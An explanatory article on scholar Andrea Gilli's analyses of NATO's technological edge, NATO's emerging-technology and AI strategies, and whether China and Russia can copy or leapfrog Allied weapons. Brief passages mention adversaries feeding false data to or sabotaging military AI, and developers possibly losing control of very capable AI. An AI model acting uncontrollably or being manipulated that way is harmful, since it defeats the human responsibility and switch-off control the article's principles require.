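# Andrea Gilli on emerging technologies and NATO's technological edge

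## Who Andrea Gilli is and what NATO has done about new technologies

Andrea Gilli is an Italian scholar of strategy who studies how new technology affects armed forces and the balance of power between them. He wrote much of this work as a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College (NDC) in Rome, where NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries, teaches officers and officials. He often writes about the Alliance's technological edge, which is the lead NATO countries have over their rivals in the performance of the equipment their forces field. He thinks rivals will find that lead harder to erase than many in NATO fear, but that to keep it, governments must change how they buy equipment.

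### Career and papers

Gilli came to the subject through the arms industry. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Andrea Gilli*, a curriculum vitae he signed in November 2023, lists a 2014 doctorate from the European University Institute near Florence on why European defence companies form alliances. From May 2014 to September 2016 he advised the board of Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company. He then held research posts at Stanford and Harvard, and in the late summer of 2017 he worked on a study of the Asia-Pacific for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compared the long-run military strength of the United States and its rivals.

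He joined the NDC in October 2018 and ran its Future of Warfare programme. One of his first projects was a workshop to collect ideas for a NATO strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). According to his CV, NATO headquarters began work on such a strategy some months later. The workshop may have prompted this work, but the timing doesn't prove it. In 2020 he advised the headquarters' policy planners on NATO 2030, the Secretary General's reform initiative.

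Gilli left his job at the NDC between February 2024 and April 2025. On 13 February 2024 he still gave the college as his main employer in *Dichiarazione ai sensi del D.lgs 14 marzo 2013, n. 33* (Gilli, 2024), a disclosure form for the Italian defence ministry. *Future Warfare* (Gilli, 2025), a set of slides from April 2025, lists him as a lecturer at the University of St Andrews in Scotland. He stayed on at the college as a non-resident fellow, a title that suggests the role is unpaid.

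His other current roles are closer to government. IAI's *Andrea Gilli*, a biography from the Rome institute for international affairs that was current in mid-2026, lists him as senior adviser to the office of Italy's undersecretary of state for defence. It also lists him as an expert mentor for DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, a NATO body that mentors and supports start-ups. The NATO Defense College Foundation's *Andrea Gilli* lists DIANA among the bodies he worked for or advised in the past, so the mentoring may have ended.

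Gilli has worked for or advised several of the institutions he assesses, including NATO headquarters, DIANA, the Italian defence ministry and a large arms manufacturer. This is worth keeping in mind when reading his work, though he does not always judge them favourably. In *Before Vegetius*, Gilli, Gilli and Petrelli (2024) judged recent EU and NATO initiatives unlikely to fix Europe's lag in innovation.

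Gilli's papers for the NATO Defense College (NDC) do not state NATO policy. The College attaches a disclaimer to its briefs attributing the views to the author alone, and it did so even for a brief by NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Defence Policy and Planning.

The NATO Defense College's *Andrea Gilli* lists sixteen papers, several of them on nuclear strategy and one on COVID-19. The University of St Andrews lists his journal articles from the same years. The main ones on technology, in approximate date order, are these:

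- *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (February 2019, with his regular co-author Mauro Gilli), on the limits of copying and spying as ways to match advanced weapons.
- *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (February 2019), on how the Alliance should get ready for AI.
- *The Brain and the Processor* (2019), on the difficulties of making people and machines work together.
- *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (2019), on the threats to NATO's superiority in military technology.
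- *NATO and 5G* (2020), on the strategic lessons of fifth-generation mobile networks.
- *"NATO-Mation": Strategies for Leading in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a longer treatment of the theme of the 2019 brief.
- *NATO 2030: new technologies, new conflicts, new partnerships*, on technology within the Alliance's reform agenda.
- *Future warfare, future skills, future professional military education*, on what officers will need to learn.
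- *Why drones have not revolutionized war* (April 2022) and *Will the drone always get through?* (December 2022), both with several co-authors, on the defences that blunt drones; an NDC paper, *Drone warfare*, takes up the same theme.
- *Climate change and military power* (March 2024), on hunting submarines in warming oceans.

### What NATO means by emerging and disruptive technologies

NATO calls the technologies in these papers "emerging and disruptive technologies", or EDTs. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traces the two adjectives to a NATO science report, where "emerging" originally meant technologies due to mature between 2020 and 2040, and "disruptive" meant those with revolutionary effects. The distinction has some use. Army Technology's *AI data space and hypersonics set to be strategic disruptors* reports a NATO assessment that quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials needed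 another ten to twenty years before armed forces would fully feel their effects. But Carnegie points out that NATO's list of priorities does not separate emerging technologies from disruptive ones.

The Council on Geostrategy's *Emerging disruptive technologies* objects to the word "disruptive", arguing that every major breakthrough disrupts what came before. Its example is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete.

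In practice, an EDT is any technology on NATO's list, which changes over time. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a policy page last updated on 30 November 2026, records the changes. In December 2019 the list had seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies (missiles and vehicles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and space. Ministers added two more in February 2022, novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion. A year later they added next-generation communication networks and dropped data as a separate area because it had become part of all the others, which left nine areas.

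Concern about NATO's technological edge stems partly from the shift of innovation to the civilian sector. During the Cold War, state laboratories and defence contractors produced much of the technology that mattered in war, and governments could steer it. The German Marshall Fund's June 2021 brief *Innovation as Adaptation* observes that NATO and its members' armed forces no longer drive progress in emerging technologies and depend on civilian partners for it. David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for emerging security challenges, similarly told reporters that the Alliance had to connect with universities and their start-ups, "not just big defence companies", according to Janes. Almost anyone can also buy commercial technology, which makes it a less secure basis for a lead.

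The other part is China and Russia. The German Marshall Fund called Chinese investment the main geopolitical motive behind the Allies' innovation plans, with Russia a lesser one. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO wrote that competitors were investing "with the goal of surpassing Allied capability development". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General, spoke in October 2021 of authoritarian regimes "racing to develop new technologies". This is evidence of rivals' spending and intentions, but it doesn't show whether the spending produces weapons as good as NATO's. Gilli is less alarmed than most about that question.

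A less discussed worry is that allied forces may no longer be able to fight together if the United States adopts a technology that smaller NATO members cannot. The German Marshall Fund feared that the new accelerator might produce a two-tier alliance, since members could choose whether to take part.

### The institutions, from 2003 to 2023

In 2003, NATO created Allied Command Transformation (ACT) in Norfolk, Virginia, its first command dedicated to preparing forces and concepts for the future. ACT set up an Innovation Hub in 2012 to draw on experts from outside the Alliance.

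The political level became active later. In December 2019 NATO leaders agreed the EDT roadmap, which ACT had first developed and which covered the original seven areas. NATO then set up an Innovation Board to coordinate the work and an Innovation Unit at headquarters. Accounts disagree on whether the unit dates from 2019 or 2020, but 2020 looks safer. The German Marshall Fund gives that year for both bodies, which fits NATO's own chronology, where the board was receiving outside advice by September 2020.

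In February 2021 NATO defence ministers endorsed "Foster and Protect", still the overarching strategy for emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs). It aims to develop and adopt dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and to guard against rivals' use of EDTs and their interference with Allied companies and research. A month later an advisory group of twelve outside experts recommended, among other things, a network of innovation centres and new ways to finance innovation.

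Stoltenberg had by then proposed a broad defence innovation initiative. According to the German Marshall Fund, it faced political obstacles, and the Allies settled for a more flexible option, an accelerator outside the common budget that members could choose to join. At the Brussels summit in June 2021, they agreed to launch it as DIANA, along with the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund for start-ups.

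NATO adopted its AI strategy in October 2021. In June 2022 it adopted a new Strategic Concept, which sets out the threats NATO faces and its response. In it, the Allies promised to invest more in new technology and described EDTs as bringing both opportunity and risk and changing the character of conflict. DIANA opened its first regional office in London in March 2023. The EUR 1 billion Innovation Fund, which 24 Allies now pay into, appointed its investment team that summer.

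### The AI strategy of 2021 and its revision

Defence ministers agreed the strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). NATO published only a summary. The German Marshall Fund had expected five-year goals for developing and deploying AI, but the summary contains no such goals and no budget.

NATO's four aims in that summary are for the Allies to lead by example in using AI responsibly, speed up its adoption, protect their AI and their ability to innovate, and guard against malicious use by states and others.

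NATO also sets six principles for the responsible use of AI. AI applications must comply with national and international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law. Humans must remain clearly responsible for them. People must be able to understand and review them to an appropriate degree. Each application needs a well-defined use, and developers must test its safety and security within that use throughout its life. Operators must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. Developers must also take steps to reduce unintended bias in applications and data.

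The six principles are commitments about process, and none rules out a particular weapon. The summary calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction", which leaves much open to interpretation and doesn't require a human to approve each use of force. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) notes that the principles draw heavily on the five that the US Defense Department had adopted a year earlier. A Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which ministers established in October 2022, is to turn the principles into something engineers can use, starting with a certification standard.

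The ministers wanted AI to become a normal part of how the Allies develop and deliver military capabilities, through proposals for specific uses and new programmes. They acknowledged that companies and universities lead the field. They also said that NATO would need skilled staff, secure data infrastructure and cyber defences as well as algorithms. Gilli calls such things complements, and he emphasises them far more than the summary does.

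NATO expected hostile actors to look for defects in Allied AI and to manipulate or sabotage it. Its answer was security certification, with threat analysis and audits to "stress-test" systems before an enemy does. NATO also expected adversaries to spread disinformation to turn the public against military AI.

The July 2024 revision kept the principles and, with small changes of wording, the four aims. But the technology had changed. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, and by 2024 NATO said it was "vital" to use generative AI, which produces text, code, images and sound, "as soon as possible" where applicable. The revised summary adds topics such as the energy AI consumes and a possible shortage of good public training data. Its passage on disinformation is longer and darker, and now covers elections and wartime morale.

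More important for adoption, the 2024 revision is firmer about how NATO will carry out the strategy. In 2021 NATO stated that national test centres under DIANA "could support" its ambitions. In 2024 it stated that it "will utilize" those centres, and it wanted an Alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI. It also wanted measurable steps to bring AI into Allied forces, through commitments in the defence planning process, in which NATO sets targets for what each member should provide. These commitments give the strategy a route into national forces that the 2021 summary did not spell out, though the public text still omits the targets.

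### Policy in 2026

Since then NATO has shifted its emphasis from inventing technologies to buying them. At the Hague summit of June 2025, where the Allies pledged to invest 5% of GDP in defence and related security, leaders also endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which aims to get new products into the armed forces within 24 months. The Ankara summit of July 2026 added a package to help newer suppliers scale up production. It consists of a first public statement of what the Allies collectively need, a call for private capital, and a scheme called the NATO Engine that gives defence firms access to factories, especially civilian ones. Leaders also launched NATO's Drone Edge, with more than USD 40 billion for counter-drone capabilities over five years. Gilli and colleagues had warned in December 2024 that start-up schemes would fail unless procurement opened to new companies, and the 2025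 and 2026 plans at least address that complaint.

Besides its AI strategy, NATO now has separate strategies for quantum technologies (2023), biotechnology and human enhancement (2024) and communication networks (June 2026). In the Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, NATO (2026) tells its own bodies to promote and accelerate the wide use of AI in digital services "with consideration for" the six principles. The Allies made a stronger commitment in 2021, to act "in accordance with" the principles, although the new strategy also refers elsewhere to adhering to principles of responsible use. When NATO cannot obtain a digital capability as a service, its order of preference is to adopt what NATO or a member already owns, then to buy off the shelf, and to build something new only as a last resort. NATO will measure progress partly by how much AI improves operational effectiveness.

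NATO's own organisation must follow the Digital Strategy. For member governments, which own most of the forces and do most of the buying, the strategy is advisory. It becomes mandatory for them only when they join the shared networks for NATO consultation and NATO-led operations.

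## Can China and Russia copy NATO's weapons?

Many analysts who worry about NATO's technological edge assume that copying a weapon is cheaper and faster than inventing one. This assumption rests on the "advantage of backwardness" that the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron described. A country that starts late can avoid the leader's research costs and spend the savings on a better version. It can also avoid dead ends, since it already knows that the technology works.

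Some good historical examples support this view. In 1905 most of the Japanese navy's warships came from British yards, and by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. In the 1930s Germany went from having no significant aircraft industry to the forefront of aviation in three years. Both examples come from *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in *International Security* in which Andrea Gilli and his brother Mauro, a researcher in Zurich, argue against this view.

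Since the 1990s, copying seems to have become easier still. Innovation has shifted to commercial firms, so many advanced components are now on sale, and spies can steal data remotely. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers and reached some fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117, an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. If any country still has the advantage of backwardness, China should. The Spectator opinion piece *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities* draws the boldest conclusion, that China has caught up with the West in technology and may have passed it.

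### Why stolen designs are not enough

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons is worthwhile only if the copier can quickly build the industry it needs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. They think both conditions held around 1900 but that neither holds for the most advanced weapons today, because weapons have become much more complex.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands by the 1950s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Any two parts may interfere with each other, and n parts form n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is about 125,000 for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of these pairs never interact, but the number of problems can still grow much faster than the number of parts. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35. Tolerances have also become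 tighter. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft detectable by radar.

To use somebody else's design, a country needs what the brothers call absorptive capacity: laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and experience from earlier projects. In the First World War a good civilian manufacturer had most of this already. Rolls-Royce delivered an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Today the requirements are far more specific to weapons. The Soviet Union learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Japan led the world in much of high technology in the 1980s and had worked with American arms makers for decades, but its F-2 fighter cost at least twice as much as the American F-16C and was no better.

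Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down, is another obstacle. Designers weigh many trade-offs, test, fail and adjust, and often can't explain afterwards why one detail worked. In War on the Rocks, the brothers quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Teams also hold more of this knowledge than individuals do. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35, so a single defector could take only a fraction of the knowledge.

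Perhaps the most persuasive example in the Gilli and Gilli article is of the United States trying to copy its own work. It needed to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. Few records survived and almost all the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 US Air Force study similarly put the cost of restarting F-22 production, six years after it stopped, at $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying 194 more aircraft. This example is weaker, since some of the money would presumably go on tooling and suppliers rather than on recovering lost knowledge.

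### The Dreadnought and the J-20

The brothers test the theory on two attempts to match a weapon that had outclassed its predecessors. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three older battleships. The F-22, which entered service in 2005, combined stealth, engines that let it cruise faster than sound without wasting fuel, and software that merged data from many sensors into one picture.

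| | Germany and the Dreadnought | China and the F-22 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1890–1916 | 1991–2018 |
| Economic growth | 88% | 3,092% (to 2017) |
| Military spending | Doubled | Rose about tenfold, from $23 billion to $228 billion (to 2017) |
| Experience at the start | Little more than a decade of building warships | Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s |
| Access to foreign know-how | Limited, and the navy ignored some of it | Massive, through purchases, joint ventures and spying |
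| Result | A match in three to five years | Still behind after about twenty years |

China seemed to have an easier task than Germany had. Germany even hindered its own efforts. Its navy had known of the all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, obstructed research on turbines. Yet by 1910–11 German firms were building modern turbines without foreign help. Krupp's 6-inch armour stopped about as much as British 8-inch plate. At Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit, against 2.45% of British ones.

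China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017. It resembles the F-22 from the front, but its sides and rear are easier to detect, and the small wings near its nose add to its radar signature. Gilli and Gilli's best evidence concerns engines. China spent some $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft, and an engine exploded in a ground test in 2015. The J-20 prototypes flew with underpowered Russian engines. China then fitted an older engine of its own, but three of the four J-20s at its main air show in November 2018 had Russian engines again. China also had trouble with simpler aircraft such as the J-11, a version of Russia's Su-27. At one point the J-11's Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flying hours, compared with four hundred for the original.

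The evidence on software is much weaker. Little is public about the J-20's radar and data fusion, which matter most, so the brothers rely on Chinese press reports of trouble with its flight-control software. Because that software is easier to write, they infer that China probably hadn't mastered radar and data fusion either. This is a plausible guess, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Their cost figures also need a correction. They put the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at about $143 million, and conclude that China saved 14 to 20%, but those prices imply a saving of 16 to 30%. This is still modest, though not trivial, for the country that has spied more than any other. Each aircraft took about twenty years from the start of the project to service, which can be read two ways. Spying saved China little time, as the brothers say, but China also took no longer than the United States,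 despite starting from a far weaker industry.

### The advice to NATO

Ten months after the article came out, Gilli and Gilli (2019) applied it to NATO in *Imitation, innovation, disruption*, a brief for the NATO Defense College. The brothers call the fears for NATO's lead real. Rivals might copy Allied weapons, leap ahead to the next generation, or use AI, quantum computing or additive manufacturing (3D printing) as a cheaper way to weaken NATO's forces. But the brothers judge that rivals face worse difficulties than NATO does, above all with ships and aircraft that have to survive against a capable enemy.

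They still recommend that NATO pursue more targeted defence investment, make better use of Allies' different industrial specialities, and experiment with new technologies so that forces can integrate them later. This fits the theory well, because if know-how is held by experienced teams, governments have to keep those teams at work, as the United States found out with Fogbank.

Fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) posed a different problem for NATO because China was the supplier. In *NATO and 5G*, Gilli (2020) listed the role of Chinese companies and the associated cybersecurity risks among the questions for the Alliance, along with military uses, radio spectrum allocation and standard-setting. A NATO overview published two months later explained the concern (NATO, 2020). Software performs more of the functions in a 5G network, so equipment suppliers get deeper access to the data. Most Allies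 had nevertheless not barred Chinese suppliers. One option was a modular network with open interfaces, which would let operators mix equipment from several vendors so that no single vendor dominates.

By NATO's account, the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE got ahead by drawing on experience from a failed attempt to enter the 3G market over a decade earlier, and then on large public investment, their own patents and a huge home market. They also faced repeated accusations of stealing intellectual property, so theft may have helped. Still, their rise looks a lot like the slow learning by trial and error that the Gillis describe, except that the latecomers ended up in the lead.

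### Objections

Robert Farley, a scholar who writes on military technology, suggested in The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) that the article could overturn scholarly thinking on how weapons spread. He also objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but leads everyone else. The brothers answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that stealth has spread remarkably little, given that the underlying science dates from the nineteenth century. Their answer works as a defence of the theory, but Farley's point may matter more for NATO, because a second-best stealth fighter could still outmatch the older aircraft that many Allies fly.

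*International Security* published responses by Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, and by Shahryar Pasandideh, along with the brothers' reply, in *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). The original article had listed Horowitz among scholars who think hardware is fairly easy to copy. He had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. After reports that China was copying American drones, he said in Penn Today's *China's beating the U.S. to market on combat drones* that American technical leadership is "not inevitable" and takes sustained effort.

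This disagreement is partly about which weapons are being considered. Horowitz's warning is most convincing for weapons that firms can assemble from commercial parts, while the Gillis' theory is most convincing for stealth fighters and nuclear submarines. Stealth fighters are among the hardest weapons to copy, so China's trouble with them is weak evidence of how it would fare with missiles or small drones. The brothers partly concede this, describing some of the missiles that threaten American forces in the Western Pacific as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated, though they expect advanced drones to become nearly as complex as manned aircraft.

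They also claim less than their title suggests. They think that China cannot catch up at a fraction of the cost and time, not that it is bound to fail. A close Chinese copy of a top American weapon within a few years, at a small part of the price, would refute them, but success after decades of heavy spending would not.

### Can China copy?

Some of the article's evidence is now out of date. The J-20s that China has built since about 2021 have Chinese engines. The aircraft carrier Fujian, which entered service in November 2025, launches its aircraft with electromagnetic catapults. China's earlier carriers used a ski-jump ramp, and the J-15 fighter could take off from it with only half its fuel or only four missiles.

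These advances were slow and expensive, as the theory predicts, but the J-20's engine problems were not permanent. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), from MITRE, an American research organisation that works for the US government, took a position between the two camps. It argued that China's efforts to absorb foreign technology had succeeded in some major areas, but that the difficulty of copying advanced technology still held it back.

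Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports an analysis by US Air Force Major Derek Ecklebe, which found that China attributes American success with stealth to advanced technology. In his account, the Americans succeeded because they used stealth as one part of an integrated air campaign. This would extend the Gillis' argument from making weapons to using them, since skill in running such a campaign also comes from practice. However, an American officer is hardly a neutral judge of what China understands, and misreading US doctrine doesn't make China's J-20 stealth fighter a worse aircraft.

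### Can China innovate on its own?

The theory of imitation has an awkward implication for NATO. A country needs much the same laboratories, test pilots and engineers to copy a fighter as to design a new one, and China has spent more than twenty-five years building them up. The barriers to imitation that long held China back could start to protect its own designs from being copied.

In December 2024 two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft appeared in flight, and neither is an obvious copy of an American aircraft in service. But a flying prototype proves little about engines, sensors or software, as the J-20's history shows. There is better evidence from combat. In May 2025 Pakistan used Chinese-built J-10C fighters against India, and US officials concluded that the J-10Cs had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. This was only one engagement, and it tested pilots, radar support and tactics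 as well as hardware, but it is some evidence that Chinese weapons can perform well in combat.

Evidence from China's civilian industries supports the same conclusion. *The World's Innovation Fire-Breathing Dragon* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, describes rapid progress in many advanced industries and predicts that it will add to China's military power. *Juggernaut or Embers of a Dying Fire* (2025), from Takshashila, an Indian policy institute, lists the AI company DeepSeek among several Chinese advances of 2025.

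The best counterargument is that China is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that patents, papers and research budgets therefore overstate China's technological strength. The Soviet Union had the same weakness in the 1960s. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of general Chinese dominance, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because a state can concentrate money and talent on a few military programmes while the rest of the economy lags.

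### Can China and Russia win by numbers?

A country with slightly worse weapons may still win if it has many more of them. US naval intelligence has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times that of the United States. Most of that capacity is for merchant ships, and Gilli and Gilli argue that commercial and naval shipbuilding now have little in common. But China's commercial shipbuilding evidently still helps its navy, which has more than 370 ships and submarines by the Pentagon's count, while the US Navy has fewer than 300. American ships are larger on average and many carry more weapons, so China's fleet is not necessarily stronger.

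Judging whether China and Russia can copy NATO's weapons takes net assessment, the systematic comparison of rivals' strengths and weaknesses, which Andrew Marshall made famous at the Pentagon. In *Net assessment*, Gilli (2021) introduced the method to NATO readers when there were several calls for the Alliance to do more of it, and asked how reliable it is and how NATO could use it. Its reliability is a fair question because a comparison of fighters can rest on engines and radar signatures, but comparing whole forces also requires weighing geography, training, stocks and the ability to replace losses.

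Russia shows the importance of producing weapons in large numbers more clearly than China does. Its leaders believe that a nation must keep up in the technological race or go under, as Zysk (2022) observes in *Is Russia a threat in emerging and disruptive technologies?* But Russia's most effective wartime copy has been a simple weapon, the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Russia obtained the drone from Iran, set up its own production with Iranian help, and by 2025 was making thousands a month, according to Ukrainian estimates. Sanctions did not stop this, and Ukrainian investigators kept finding Western chips in the wreckage.

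The Gillis' theory can explain how Russia copied the Shahed. The drone has few parts, uses commercial electronics and doesn't need a stealth coating, so the barriers to copying it are about as low as they were for battleships in 1906. Russia also had the inventor's willing help, which China never had with the F-22. This is a problem for NATO because weapons this easy to copy can still do great damage. Ammunition is another example. NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, warned in 2025 that Russia was producing as much of it in three months as the whole Alliance did in a year.

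Iskandarov and Gawliczek (2026) see contradictory trends in Russia's military prospects but are clear about the economics of drones. They cite Russia's incursion into Poland in September 2025 as an example of cheap drones met by expensive defences. About twenty drones crossed the border, and NATO sent F-35s, among the most complex aircraft ever built, to shoot some down.

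## Do AI, autonomy, quantum and space give rivals a shortcut?

Stealth fighters are hard to copy because the hardware is so complex, but AI is mostly software. A rival might skip decades of work on engines and coatings by putting commercial programs into ordinary weapons. In *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (2019), Gilli argued that three fears about AI were exaggerated: that it would suddenly shift wealth between countries, that it would suddenly shift military power, and that it would drag states into wars nobody wanted. He concluded that NATO should embrace the technology through a deliberate transformation, which he called "NATO-mation".

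### A sudden shift of wealth

Gilli argues that AI could upset the world economy quickly only if it took just a few years to change how countries create wealth and only some countries could keep up.

New technologies have often taken much longer than that. The steam engine needed about a century to have its full effect. Computers arrived in the early 1950s but barely affected productivity statistics until the mid-1990s. People first had to improve other technologies, build infrastructure and change how they worked.

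Gilli admits that the fuel engine and electricity had faster effects. But he reasons that a technology with large, immediate effects must be easy to obtain, so few countries would fall behind. A country that spent heavily on it might even end up subsidising its competitors.

Electricity is an odd example of a fast technology, since economic historians usually treat it as another slow one. American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. This supports Gilli's general point about delay, but it leaves little evidence that fast technologies spread evenly. AI might spread unevenly because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. A few countries could get rich from AI quickly while the rest rent it from them.

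### A sudden shift of military power

On weapons, Gilli argues that if AI is easy to turn into military power, competitors will soon catch up or find countermeasures, and nobody will keep a lead for long. If it is hard, change will come slowly and NATO will have time to respond.

Gilli thinks it is hard for rivals to use new technologies as a shortcut. In the mid-nineteenth century the French navy tried to offset British superiority with new technology. Steam engines freed its ships from the wind but gave them little endurance, iron hulls sank when hit, and explosive shells had a shorter range than solid shot. These inventions took almost a century to transform naval warfare. The rivalry also shows how short a lead can be. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad, the Gloire, in November 1859, and Britain launched the larger HMS Warrior thirteen months later.

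Software also creates problems. A small error in automatic path control can take a vessel or aircraft beyond its safe depth or altitude, and an enemy can feed false data to machine-learning systems. Commercial products often fail against simple countermeasures because they were not designed for combat. Gilli therefore expected competent armed forces to deploy intelligent machines only as fast as they solved such problems.

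The dilemma makes it unlikely that a rival will gain a lasting lead over NATO, but NATO also worries about losing its own. If AI spreads so easily that nobody can keep an advantage, NATO can't keep one either. Missiroli, who was NATO's Assistant Secretary General for Emerging Security Challenges until November 2020, comes close to this conclusion in *High Tech, Low Take* (2021). He is alarmed that the West may lose the superiority it has had for fifty years because digital technology spreads so quickly through consumer markets. Gilli also expects easy technology to spread, but he finds this reassuring because it stops rivals from dominating.

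By late 2026, AI models were spreading about as fast as Missiroli feared. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and only some months behind the frontier. By comparison, China had spent about twenty years on its answer to the F-22. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Even Russia, which Gilli thought lacked the technological base to compete in AI, could download these models.

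A lead of a few months would matter little in a long war, because both sides would have time to adapt, but it could matter a lot if one side acted at the right moment. The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing one, and its monopoly lasted only four years. An attacker with a brief advantage in finding software flaws could likewise do great damage on the first day of a war. But armed forces often take years to put new software to use, so a country that gets a model six months later than its rival is still ahead if it integrates the model two years sooner.

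### Why invest at all?

The dilemma complicates Gilli's advice that NATO should invest. If AI is easy to use, the investment may also help NATO's rivals, and if it is hard to use, NATO seems to have no reason to hurry.

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Gilli suggests that Putin may have wanted to cause panic and slow NATO down. He would encourage Russia's defence ministry if it really wanted to move money from nuclear weapons and submarines to "unproven, unreliable and combat-ineffective technologies". He offers no evidence about Putin's motives, and panic seems at least as likely to speed NATO up. It also isn't clear why NATO should embrace these technologies if they would waste Russia's money.

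Gilli's best answer is his argument about complements, the other things a technology needs to be useful. When a technology makes one task cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use along with it. Drones made live video from distant places cheap, so armed forces needed more bandwidth to carry the video and more analysts to watch it. Shortages of both then limited what the drones could do. According to Gilli's 2025 slides, a single Global Hawk surveillance drone in the 2003 Iraq war used five times the satellite communications of the 1991 Gulf War.

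If algorithms are available to everyone, the advantage goes to countries with the networks, data and trained people to use them. These take years to build, so Gilli's advice that NATO start early makes sense even if AI changes war slowly. But for the same reason, a well-prepared rival could gain a lasting advantage.

AI may also weaken the argument from complements, because it can supply some complements itself. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software review drone video that its analysts had no time to watch.

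### Machines that escalate crises

Some analysts fear that algorithms, which lack human judgement, will misread an opponent and turn a diplomatic crisis into a war. Gilli answers that automation in weapons is old. Late nineteenth-century torpedoes kept their depth and corrected their course automatically, and early twentieth-century naval guns relied on mechanical devices to aim at long range. But these machines didn't have to judge an enemy's intentions, which is the task that worries the analysts.

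He calls the fear of misread signals reasonable, but says it assumes that states have battle-proven autonomous weapons with all the necessary complements. This seems backwards, since a system can be dangerous because it works badly. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches after its satellites detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. He might have had less time to question a warning from a faster, more automated system.

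Hill (2020), NATO's legal adviser until February 2020, warns in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* that faster action could also look escalatory or seem to evade the control of the North Atlantic Council, where the Allies take political decisions. A 2026 study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and the office of NATO's chief scientist reached conclusions between those of Gilli and the pessimists. It found that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which depends on the damage done, but that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for people to miscalculate.

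Gilli's 2019 brief covers software errors, false data and escalation, and his 2025 slides add cyberattacks and disinformation. He mentions the fear of a machine revolt only as an old cultural theme that runs from the Golem to *The Terminator*. The brief does not cover whether developers could lose control of very capable AI, whether AI could help small groups make biological weapons, or whether AI could speed up AI research. The last omission matters most for his dilemma, because a lead of months could grow if the leader's models did much of the work of developing their successors.

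### The 2020 paper and its foreword

*NATO-Mation* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a longer set of proposals for an AI strategy, ten months before NATO adopted one. It proposed a "3S" approach. The college's web page for the paper has only the foreword, by General André Lanata, the French officer who then led Allied Command Transformation (ACT). Lanata does not define the three S's, but he says ACT's motto, which begins "Start Small, Think Big, and Scale Up", expresses the same approach.

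In *The Alliance in the loop*, Berger (2021) gives a fuller list of the paper's priorities, starting with ethical principles and a more innovative workforce. The Allies should then use wargames and exercises to work out which kinds of AI deserve investment, spend more on research, and seek multilateral limits on autonomous weapons. Arms control is a notable addition because Gilli had written in 2019 that an AI arms race was nothing to worry about.

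Lanata is more enthusiastic about AI than Gilli was in 2019. He calls it a "game changer" that will radically improve every military function. He also cites, without endorsing, the American scholar Frank Hoffman's view that AI may alter the nature of war. Gilli's 2025 slides include the line "War is not changing, it's just being waged".

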